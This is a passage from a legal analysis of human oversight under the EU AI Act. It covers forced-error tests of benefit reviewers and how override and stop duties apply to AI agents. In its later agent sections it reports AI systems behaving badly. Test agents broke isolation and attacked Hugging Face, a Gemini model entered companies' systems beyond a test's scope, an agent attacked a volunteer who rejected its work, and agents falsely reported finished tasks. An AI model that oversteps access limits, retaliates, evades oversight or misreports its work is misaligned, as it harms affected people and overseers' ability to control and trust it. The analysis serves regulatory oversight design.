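| Checklist | An auditor ticks off training, a warning about automation bias and a working stop function | A few days of an auditor's time | Whether reviewers catch any errors |
| Test of overseers | Reviewers work through files with known errors, and an assessor counts what they catch and what they wrongly overturn | 48 hours of reviewers' time for 400 files, plus specialist design and analysis | How they perform on an ordinary day, or in another city |
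| Comparison of designs | Separate groups use different screens or working methods | At least double, and often several rounds | Whether the better design also suits other users |
| Checklist first, test if the result is unclear | Only doubtful cases go to a test | Between the two | Failures behind a clear but misleading checklist |

The last option is the paper's suggestion for combining the two approaches, and it saves money. But an unclear checklist is a poor trigger for a test. The reviewers in the earlier example who added 48 errors a month had training, documents and an override button, so their checklist would have been clear and would not have triggered a test. Large potential harm or suspicious records would be better triggers.

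Checklists can also grow without limit, because each item can be split into more specific ones. It is unclear how often to repeat them and whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new assessment. Tests need people trained in psychology or user research, whom a small company is unlikely to employ.

The paper also warns that, without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any oversight design in hindsight as the best one possible. The technical documentation offers some protection, because an inspector can ask when the company wrote its assessment. If the company decided before the trial that reviewers should catch at least 70% of planted errors, and they caught 60%, it has to explain the gap. If it chose the target after seeing the result, meeting that target doesn't show that the oversight complies.

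### Putting deliberate mistakes to reviewers

AESIA's guide describes a practical form of the second option, a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs, in an environment with the same kind of data and cases as live use. The deployer runs it before introducing the system and again as training, then analyses how people respond. In the guide's example of an aid system, the software proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct range.

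The mode may run only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a wrong decision. This is a sound rule for real families' files, but it means that reviewers know they are being tested. To avoid this, a city could put invented applications into the ordinary queue and block the letters, so that no family could receive a wrong decision. AESIA's guide does not include this method, and reviewers would spend time on invented families while real ones waited. Reviewing 100 such files a month would take 12 hours.

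The guide also recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did in each case, because overrides can't be counted without both. Yet its list of 32 useful documents includes manuals describing the forced-error mode but no report of that mode's results, so a provider could collect every document on the list without learning whether any reviewer had caught a mistake.

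The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones, which tend to look plausible. An amount wildly out of line with a family's income would be easy to spot. The city can instead use real errors from the monthly sample described in the previous section. Six months of samples would give about 108 errors, but about 90 of them would come from the minority's files, so the city would have to weight the results or select among the errors.

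The proportion of wrong files affects both the length of the test and its accuracy. At the real rate of one in twenty, the test would need 2,000 files to include 100 errors, which would take 240 hours, or a third of the team's month. At one in four, 400 files are enough. But reviewers who find an error in every fourth file soon learn to look for them, so a shorter test is likely to overstate how well they catch errors in their normal work.

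### What an authority could conclude from the result

Suppose the city runs the shorter test and its reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors. The true detection rate may not be exactly 60%, because another 100 errors might have given a slightly different count. The 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated tests, runs from about 50% to 69%. If the reviewers had caught 15 of only 25 planted errors, the rate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 41% to 77%.

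If the company claimed in its documentation that trained caseworkers catch 75% of errors, only the larger test would be precise enough to contradict the claim. Results for individuals are even less precise, and the city should not discipline anyone based on them. With the 100 errors divided among six people, each sees about 17, and a reviewer who catches 10 of them could have a true rate anywhere between about 36% and 78%.

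No law sets a minimum rate, so an authority could not declare a breach simply because the rate was 60%. It could conclude, more narrowly, that about 120 of the 300 wrong recommendations would get past the reviewers every month at the tested rate, and that the company must treat this as residual risk under Article 9. If the company had assumed a much higher rate when it judged that risk acceptable, the authority could also conclude that this judgement was no longer justified.

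The authority could not conclude that reviewers catch 60% of errors in live work, where errors are rarer and the queue is longer. The test also would not show who was responsible for the missed errors. Reviewers may have missed them because the screen was bad, which is the company's responsibility, or because they had only 7.2 minutes per file, which is the city's. Repeating the test with 20 minutes per file would help to separate the two causes.

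The detection rate also leaves out the errors that reviewers add. Suppose the reviewers overturn 12 of the 300 correct recommendations in the 400 test files. That is 4%, with an interval from about 2.3% to 6.9%. As calculated earlier, a team that catches 60% of errors makes matters worse once it overturns more than about 3.2% of correct recommendations. Because that threshold lies inside the interval, the test would not show whether the city was better off with or without its reviewers. Telling 4% from 3.2% with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 correct recommendations.

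Reviewers who check only recommended refusals cannot add a wrongful refusal, so the detection rate would be enough to show whether review reduces that harm. That simpler proof is a benefit to the company, in addition to the arrangement's other merits.

Comparing two screens can partly make up for the lack of a pass mark. If a second group uses a screen that shows the documents before the recommendation, and catches 80 of the same 100 errors, the improvement is probably between 8 and 32 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. The company could then hardly defend the old screen as an appropriate measure, because it knew of a better one that cost little. But if each test had only 25 errors, catching 20 instead of 15 could easily be luck.

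How much this evidence counts depends on how the authority reads "effectively". On the capability reading, 60 caught errors are good evidence for the company. On the result reading, the authority will want to see the overall effect of the oversight, including the wrong overrides.

### Signs that oversight exists only on paper

Most inspectors will start with records, since a test takes weeks to organise. Three failures are especially common in the cases described so far: reviewers approve almost everything, spend seconds on each file, or have reason to fear the consequences of overriding the system. Each failure leaves traces, but these can also have harmless explanations.

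| Sign in the records | Possible harmless explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers follow nearly every recommendation | The software is better than anyone assumed | Compare the number of overrides with errors found in a sample |
| Files close within seconds | Reviewers read the documents outside the system | Times by type of recommendation, and whether anyone opened the documents |
| An override needs extra forms or a manager's approval | The city collects reasons to help the company improve | Whether overrides fell when the rule began |
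| Managers often restore the software's recommendation | Reviewers override too readily | Have independent caseworkers decide those files again |
| Nobody has ever used the stop function | Nothing has gone wrong | Ask the city to carry out a drill |
| The log contains only the final decision | An old version of the software | Ask how the city counts overrides |

An inspector who knows the software's error rate can use a team's approval rate to work out the most errors the team can have caught. A reviewer can correct a wrong recommendation only by overriding it, so she cannot have caught more errors than she made overrides. If 300 of 6,000 recommendations are wrong, a team that follows 99% of all recommendations has made 60 overrides and caught at most a fifth of the errors. A team that follows 99.9% has caught at most six. At 95% or below, as with the invented teams compared earlier, the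 rate does not show whether the team caught many errors or few.

Average review times can mislead in a similar way. If reviewers spent 10 seconds on each of the 4,000 grants and divided the rest of their month among the refusals, they would have about 21 minutes for each refusal. Their average would be 7.2 minutes per file, the same as for a team that treated every file alike. Ten seconds per grant would still be a problem under data protection law, but it would not show that reviewers neglect the families most at risk.

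Penalties for overriding are the hardest to find in a log, because their main effect is to deter overrides. An inspector has to look at other paperwork: appraisal forms, team targets, and emails asking why a reviewer departs from the system so often. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) says that this person "needs a real job", and personnel files are one place to check whether a city has created one. If a reviewer's job description mentions closing cases but not checking the software, and her appraisal counts only closed cases, her override button is of limited use.

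An inspector may also find evidence of inadequate oversight in the company's own documents. Instructions that tell the deployer to "ensure human review of all outputs", without giving a review time per file or describing typical errors, leave the city to work out how to make that review effective. The inspector could ask the company which caseworkers it had in mind, how many files a day it expected them to handle, and how it knew they would manage.

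None of these signs would be safe to use as a fixed rule. If an authority announced that following more than 99% of recommendations counted as a breach, managers' simplest response would be to ask each reviewer for a few more overrides a day. The rate would look better, but more families entitled to aid would be refused it. An inspector can use the records to decide where to look, but she still needs files with known answers to find out whether reviewers are catching the mistakes.

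## Applying the override and stop duties to AI agents

In all the tests described so far, reviewers judged one recommendation per file. Suppose the software company replaces its housing software with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human input between steps. For each application, the agent opens the documents, queries the income register, writes to the applicant or her employer, records figures in the city's file, and then pays the aid or sends a refusal. It takes an average of 40 actions per application, or 240,000 a month. If the six reviewers had to approve every action in their 720 working hours a month, they would have 10.8 seconds for each.

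If the agent gets 300 of the 6,000 applications wrong, as the old software did, and a single wrong action causes each error, only one action in 800 is wrong, compared with one in 20 of the old software's recommendations. Reviewers who had to approve every action would have less time to find an error and less reason to expect one.

### When an agent is a high-risk system

The AI Act does not mention agents, but according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, its definition of an AI system covers them because it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, however, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are not necessarily high-risk. For example, Article 14 does not require human oversight of an agent that maintains a company's website,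 even if the agent could delete the whole site.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 bring more agents into the high-risk class. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as together they serve a high-risk purpose. The software company therefore could not avoid Article 14 by dividing the work among four agents, one each to read payslips, query registers, calculate entitlement and pay. Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable, such as booking the housing office's meeting rooms. The payslip reader is not separable, because any income it misreads goes straight into the decision.

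Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Suppose the city buys an office assistant advertised for "any administrative task" and uses it for housing aid. Because of that advertising, the provider would have to give the city everything Article 14 requires, including a stop function suitable for benefit payments.

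If the provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, the city changes the assistant's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the duty to act can then pass to the party less able to stop the system. The original provider must normally help the new one, unless it has specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The city would then have to add override and stop functions to another company's product with no right to that company's help. It would do better to buy an agent designed for benefits offices.

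The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* presents the Commission's view of agents as a confirmation ("AI brokers" and "RIA" here mean AI agents and the AI Act). The Commission's online FAQ answer, *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, is more cautious and describes the Commission's regulatory considerations as "only preliminary at this stage". The May guidelines are also a draft, and paragraph 75 combines linked agents only for classification.

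### What points (d) and (e) require

Under Article 14(4)(d), in the European Commission's consolidated text, an overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An agent's bank transfer is not obviously an "output". The Act's definition of an AI system mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, but only as examples. A transfer should count too, because otherwise overseers could override the agent's advice but not its actions.

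"Any particular situation" could mean each application or each action. Even if it means each action, the provision requires only that the overseer *can* decide, not that she does so 240,000 times a month. But she must be able to use that power when she needs it. If a payment reaches the recipient before she could have known about it, she can no longer disregard or override it, so point (d) is satisfied only if she can still reverse it.

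A reviewer disregards a recommendation by not acting on it, overrides it by substituting her own decision, and reverses it by undoing it after it has taken effect. Because the Act joins these verbs with "or", a provider can argue that it need not offer all three for every action. But at least one must work, so if an action cannot be reversed, the reviewer must be able to disregard or override it before it takes effect. This is the best textual argument for requiring prior approval, though only for irreversible actions.

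The draft standard on human oversight has separate clauses for disregard, override and reverse, and another for "Safe state transition", according to the contents list published by DIN. The headings do not show whether a system must offer all of them.

Point (e) requires that overseers can "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it through a stop button "or a similar procedure". Intervening can be less drastic than stopping. For example, a reviewer might withdraw the agent's permission to make payments but let it continue reading documents. The phrase "similar procedure" lets the provider choose the form of the stop mechanism, so a switch that prevents the agent from making payments and sending letters could be enough even if the software keeps running.

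The stop procedure must allow the system to halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also notes that only private parties can use this stop function. A market surveillance authority can, however, order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

### Speed and volume

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so an agent that runs day and night acts every 10.8 seconds on average. Between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, it would take about 20,700 actions, including about 340 payments and 170 refusals. If the agent started to misread payslips on Friday night, nobody would be in the office to press the stop button until Monday. Under the reaction-time test described earlier, detection alone would take up to 62 hours.

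The company could let the agent prepare cases at any time but release payments and letters only during office hours. This would delay a grant by up to 62 hours over a weekend. But if refusals had doubled, reviewers could notice on Monday morning and hold them all.

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that oversight can be costly and undermine the main advantage of agents, that they work by themselves. But the Act has no exception for systems that are inconvenient to oversee. If the housing agent saves money only when nobody checks its refusals, the city should limit the agent to preparing files and leave refusals to caseworkers.

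Many agents ask their users for approval as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this makes it harder to distinguish the user from the overseer. A reviewer who gives the agent a batch of files and then answers its requests wants the batch finished, so she has a reason to approve them. Article 26(2) does not prohibit one person from doing both jobs, but the city could reduce the conflict by having a colleague approve the refusals.

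Reviewers also need to see more than the agent's own account of its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites research in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. The approval screen should therefore show the payslip and the bank details themselves, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary cannot check whether it is true.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

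A later review may come too late for some actions, such as emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that retrospective oversight is not enough if an action's irreversible effects leave an unacceptable residual risk. The provider must then add confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a way to undo them where feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. The risk matters as well as the irreversibility. For example, an email confirming receipt of an application cannot be unsent, but it is harmless.

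The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a similar view in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the statement's abstract calls for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The statement is advice and does not interpret Article 14.

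The table sorts the housing agent's monthly actions by whether the city can reverse their effects. The numbers are illustrative. The 2,000 refusals take 20 minutes each, as before. They include 300 files that the agent closes because the applicant missed a deadline for sending documents.

| Action | Number a month | Can the city reverse the effect? | Approval beforehand? | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
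| Read documents and registers | 150,000 | Little to reverse | No, but limit which registers the agent can open | None |
| Enter figures and notes in the city's file | 74,000 | Yes, until a decision relies on them | No, reviewers check them with the decision | None |
| Send routine letters to applicants | 9,500 | Usually, with a second letter | No, if the wording is fixed | None |
| Write to employers or landlords | 500 | No | Yes | 25 hours (3 minutes each) |
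| Make a first payment to a new or changed bank account | 400 | Only if the recipient returns the money | Yes | 13 hours (2 minutes each) |
| Make other first payments | 3,600 | Partly, by stopping later payments | No, but cap the amount and check a sample | Remaining time |
| Refuse an application or close a file | 2,000 | Legally yes, but perhaps too late for the family | Yes | 667 hours |

**Payment** errors differ in whom they harm. If the agent grants aid to a family that does not qualify, the city loses money, and the family may later have to repay what it has already spent. If the agent enters the wrong account number, a family that qualifies cannot pay its rent. The second error more directly threatens the interests that Article 14(2) protects, so the table requires approval for new and changed accounts. Under data protection law, the city would still need a national law to make the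 other payments without a reviewer.

A letter can cause harm that a later correction cannot undo. The city can withdraw a wrongful refusal, but by then the family may have given up its flat. A letter asking an employer to confirm someone's pay reveals that she has applied for housing aid, and a second letter cannot undo that disclosure. Before approving such a request, a reviewer should ask whether the applicant could supply proof of pay herself.

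Deadlines are harder to oversee because they can pass without the agent doing anything. A reviewer can check a file before the agent closes it, including whether the request for documents reached the right address. But if the agent never sent the request, or left a finished file in a queue, she has nothing to approve. The software therefore has to alert someone when a file has not moved for several days. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers also document the consequences of not performing an action. If a family's rent is due in 14 days, a grant that waits 15 days for approval harms them as much as a wrongful refusal.

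Reviewers would approve 2,900 actions beforehand, about 1.2% of the total, which would take 705 of their 720 hours. In the remaining 15 hours, they could properly check 45 of the 4,000 grants, and about one of those would be wrong. The city could learn very little from one wrong grant a month about whether the agent's grants were getting worse. It would have to hire another reviewer or take some powers away from the agent. For example, if the agent could no longer write to employers or landlords, reviewers could check 75 more grants.

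An agent need not stop all its work while an action waits for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes holding back only the steps that depend on that action, and reassessing them against current information once someone has decided. If the family reports a new job while a payment waits three days for approval, the agent should recalculate the amount before paying. Letting the other work continue makes approval less burdensome for the city, so the city has less reason to abandon it.

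### Halting midway through a task

Suppose a reviewer notices that the agent is misreading foreign payslips and presses the stop button while 50 applications are in progress. The agent comes to a halt, but not in a safe state. In one application, it has ordered a payment but not yet recorded it, so it might pay again after a restart. In another, it has recorded a refusal but not sent the letter, so the family does not know that it should appeal.

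Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no clearly defined safe state to return to. This objection is strong if a safe state means the situation before the agent acted. But point (e) requires only that the system can *halt* in a safe state, and it can do so even if nobody can restore the earlier situation. The software company could define a safe state for the housing agent as follows:

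- No new payment or letter leaves the city.
- The bank has either completed or cancelled every payment already ordered, and the city's file records which.
- Every unfinished application appears in a caseworker's queue with its next deadline.
- Families who already receive aid continue to be paid by a separate system.

The last condition matters because a stop button that cut off all payments would harm more people than the misread payslips.

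A safe state can also become unsafe over time. If the agent stayed off for a month, the six reviewers would fall 3,840 applications behind, as calculated earlier. Stopping the agent for two days would not harm most families, but after two weeks some would miss their rent. The city therefore needs a way to work without the agent, such as borrowing caseworkers from other departments. Perez's proposals for reform include fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

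The way the system stops affects what the city can repair afterwards. Perez lists several points at which someone can halt an agent, including the AI model that generates its instructions, its connections to other services, the servers and the power supply. Each stops something different, and none undoes effects that have already occurred. Cutting the power may also lose or damage the logs. The housing company should design a stop that preserves them, because the city needs them to find every foreign payslip the agent misread before eleven o'clock.

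### Several agents and several companies

If the company divides the work among four linked agents, the Commission's draft counts them as one high-risk system, so a stop under point (e) would naturally have to halt all four. A button that stopped the paying agent but let the letter-writing agent keep sending refusals would not halt "the system". The company is selling the four as one product, and a reviewer who sees a wrong refusal cannot be expected to know which agent caused it. Both points count against a possible objection that the draft combines the agents only for classification.

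Stopping an agent is harder when different companies control its parts. The housing agent might use a model that one firm operates on another's servers, and order payments through the city's bank. The Act requires these parties to inform each other more than to act together. If the city has reason to think a system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority. The provider must correct the system and tell its customers. Reports of serious incidents must reach the authority within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. Perez notes that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

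Contracts can close part of this gap. If the bank agreed to hold the agent's payments for 24 hours, a reviewer could use that time to cancel wrong payments that nobody could otherwise reverse. The delay would be a small burden for most families, and the city could exempt urgent cases that a caseworker has approved.

An incident in July 2026 shows why the city should not rely only on its own staff to notice a problem. During an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, run with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate. According to Perez, about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack and blocked it, but could not tell where it came from. OpenAI did not establish until four days later that its own agents were responsible.

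This was not an Article 14 case, because the agents were being tested and had no high-risk purpose under the Act. It also provides little evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. But it is good evidence that the organisation running an agent may learn of a problem later than the people affected. In the housing office, an employer who receives the same letter five times may notice the problem before any reviewer does. The city should give such people a number to call, and whoever answers should be able to have the agent stopped.

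The incident also exposed a gap in how laws describe stopping. Perez found that none of the 40 AI laws, standards and policies he surveyed covers the channel between agents in a group. Reviewers who look only at each agent's final output would miss errors that one agent passes to another. If the payslip reader recorded an income of €11,000 instead of €1,100, the system could refuse the family even if the other three agents did their jobs correctly. The log should therefore include the messages between agents, and the stop function should cut them off too.

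### Behaviour the provider did not foresee

The provider can warn overseers only about limitations it knows of. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent built with OpenClaw that contributed to a software project in February 2026. When a volunteer rejected its contribution, the agent published an article attacking him. This was not a high-risk use either. A warning in the instructions would have helped only if someone had foreseen such a reaction. But if a person had to approve anything the agent published, the article would have needed approval whatever the agent's reason for writing it.

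Gardhouse and colleagues object that an automatic shutdown needs triggers specified in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in new situations. Approval based on the *effect* of an action avoids much of this difficulty, because the company only has to list what the agent can do to people outside the office. That list is short for a housing agent that can only read, record, write letters and pay, but it would be almost endless for an agent with unrestricted internet access.

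Limits on an agent's access are a stronger safeguard than instructions to the agent. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model treated the credentials it used as within the scope of the test. An agent can misunderstand a boundary that exists only in its instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that training may have rewarded a model for avoiding oversight, so the provider must place the constraints outside the model. For example, a payment limit on the housing agent's bank account holds even if the agent misreads its instructions.

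*AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD (a different body from AESIA), has adopted a rule of thumb for such risks. An agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data, and takes autonomous action that affects individuals. The housing agent does all three, because applicants supply the documents, the files contain income and health data, and the agent pays or refuses aid. If it only prepared drafts, it would no longer take autonomous action. As it stands, the agent needs oversight under the rule, but the rule does not specify how much.

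Some agents also change after they are sold. If the housing agent kept notes from one file to the next, it might gradually start treating applicants from one housing estate as likely fraudsters, even though no engineer had changed the software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this behavioural drift. A provider that cannot detect or trace this drift cannot show that the agent is still the one it assessed before the sale. The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market.

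### Whether to change the agents or the law

Legal writers disagree about whether points (d) and (e) can work for agents. The most optimistic position is that providers can comply by arranging oversight in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that built-in limits, together with automatic triggers that hand a case to a person, are compatible with both points. The housing example partly supports this because reviewers need to approve only about one action in 80, but those approvals take almost all of their time. The approach also depends on the provider being able to list the actions that might cause serious harm, so it suits an agent with a narrow task and few tools much better than a general office assistant.

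Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise Article 14 for treating oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control of agents also depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. The criticism is partly unfair, because Article 14(3) allows providers to build oversight measures into the system and Article 12 requires automatic logging. Overseers must still be natural persons, so monitoring software can support them but not replace them.

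This distinction may look like a formality, because at 240,000 actions a month the software determines which ones people see. Suppose it flags 4,800 actions, or 2%, including 240 of the 300 wrong ones. At two minutes each, reviewers need 160 hours a month, which is more than one full-time post. The other 60 errors are among the 235,200 unflagged actions. Meaningful human oversight therefore also requires someone to sample those actions, know which errors the monitoring software tends to miss, and be able to change its settings. Even on the lenient reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the ability to override is of little use to a reviewer who cannot find the 60 errors.

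The claim that some agents cannot lawfully serve high-risk uses applies only to agents whose drift nobody can trace. A provider can often prevent untraceable drift by giving the agent a fixed set of tools, no memory between files, and updates that the company tests first. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the requirements as already binding, but it appeared in April 2026, before the amendment moved their start to December 2027 for systems such as the housing agent.

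Caseworkers also change their habits without anyone tracing it, but a caseworker who becomes suspicious of one estate affects about a sixth of the files, whereas an agent affects all of them. The Act also makes the provider responsible for showing that its system still meets the requirements, so the claim is right on its narrow terms.

The last position is that the law has to change. Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, a policy organisation, conclude that EU policymakers will need to change course soon. They argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. They also read Article 26 as not requiring deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading gives too little weight to deployers' duty to follow the instructions for use.

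Gardhouse and Oueslati want harmonised standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance from the Commission's AI Office for the providers of the underlying models. They do not ask for a new text of Article 14. In an earlier report, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, The Future Society predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The draft standard on human oversight does at least have a clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible.

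Perez's proposals would need legislation. He wants everyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain the ability to halt it, a public authority to have emergency powers to order a halt, and supervisors and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence. He supports his case with reports of AI incidents, which two language models classified independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing was usually legal authority, but in incidents involving agents and in those involving physical harm, it was usually the technical means.

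Perez acknowledges limits in the data. They come from a collection of incidents in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often people stop AI systems successfully. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved agents, and the two models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it. Still, the finding on agents supports Article 14(4)(e) as it stands, because the provision requires the technical means that were missing. The finding gives less support to a new public power, which would not help if an agent had no working stop function.

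EU officials say the existing rules give regulators the tools they need, but legal experts Soares consulted question how far those powers extend. Legislators could have revised the requirements in July 2026 but left their core unchanged, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes.

For the housing agent, the present wording of points (d) and (e) is adequate. It allows the city to require approval for the 2,900 actions that can do lasting harm, and a standard could define a safe state without a change to the Act. No amendment could undo the effect of a letter that an employer has already read. The argument for legislation is stronger where a stop depends on companies that are not providers of the high-risk system. A harmonised standard cannot oblige a cloud firm to shut down a server, or give an inspector the power to order it. For now, the city has to get the necessary promises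 from the company that sells it the agent, which in turn needs them from its own suppliers.
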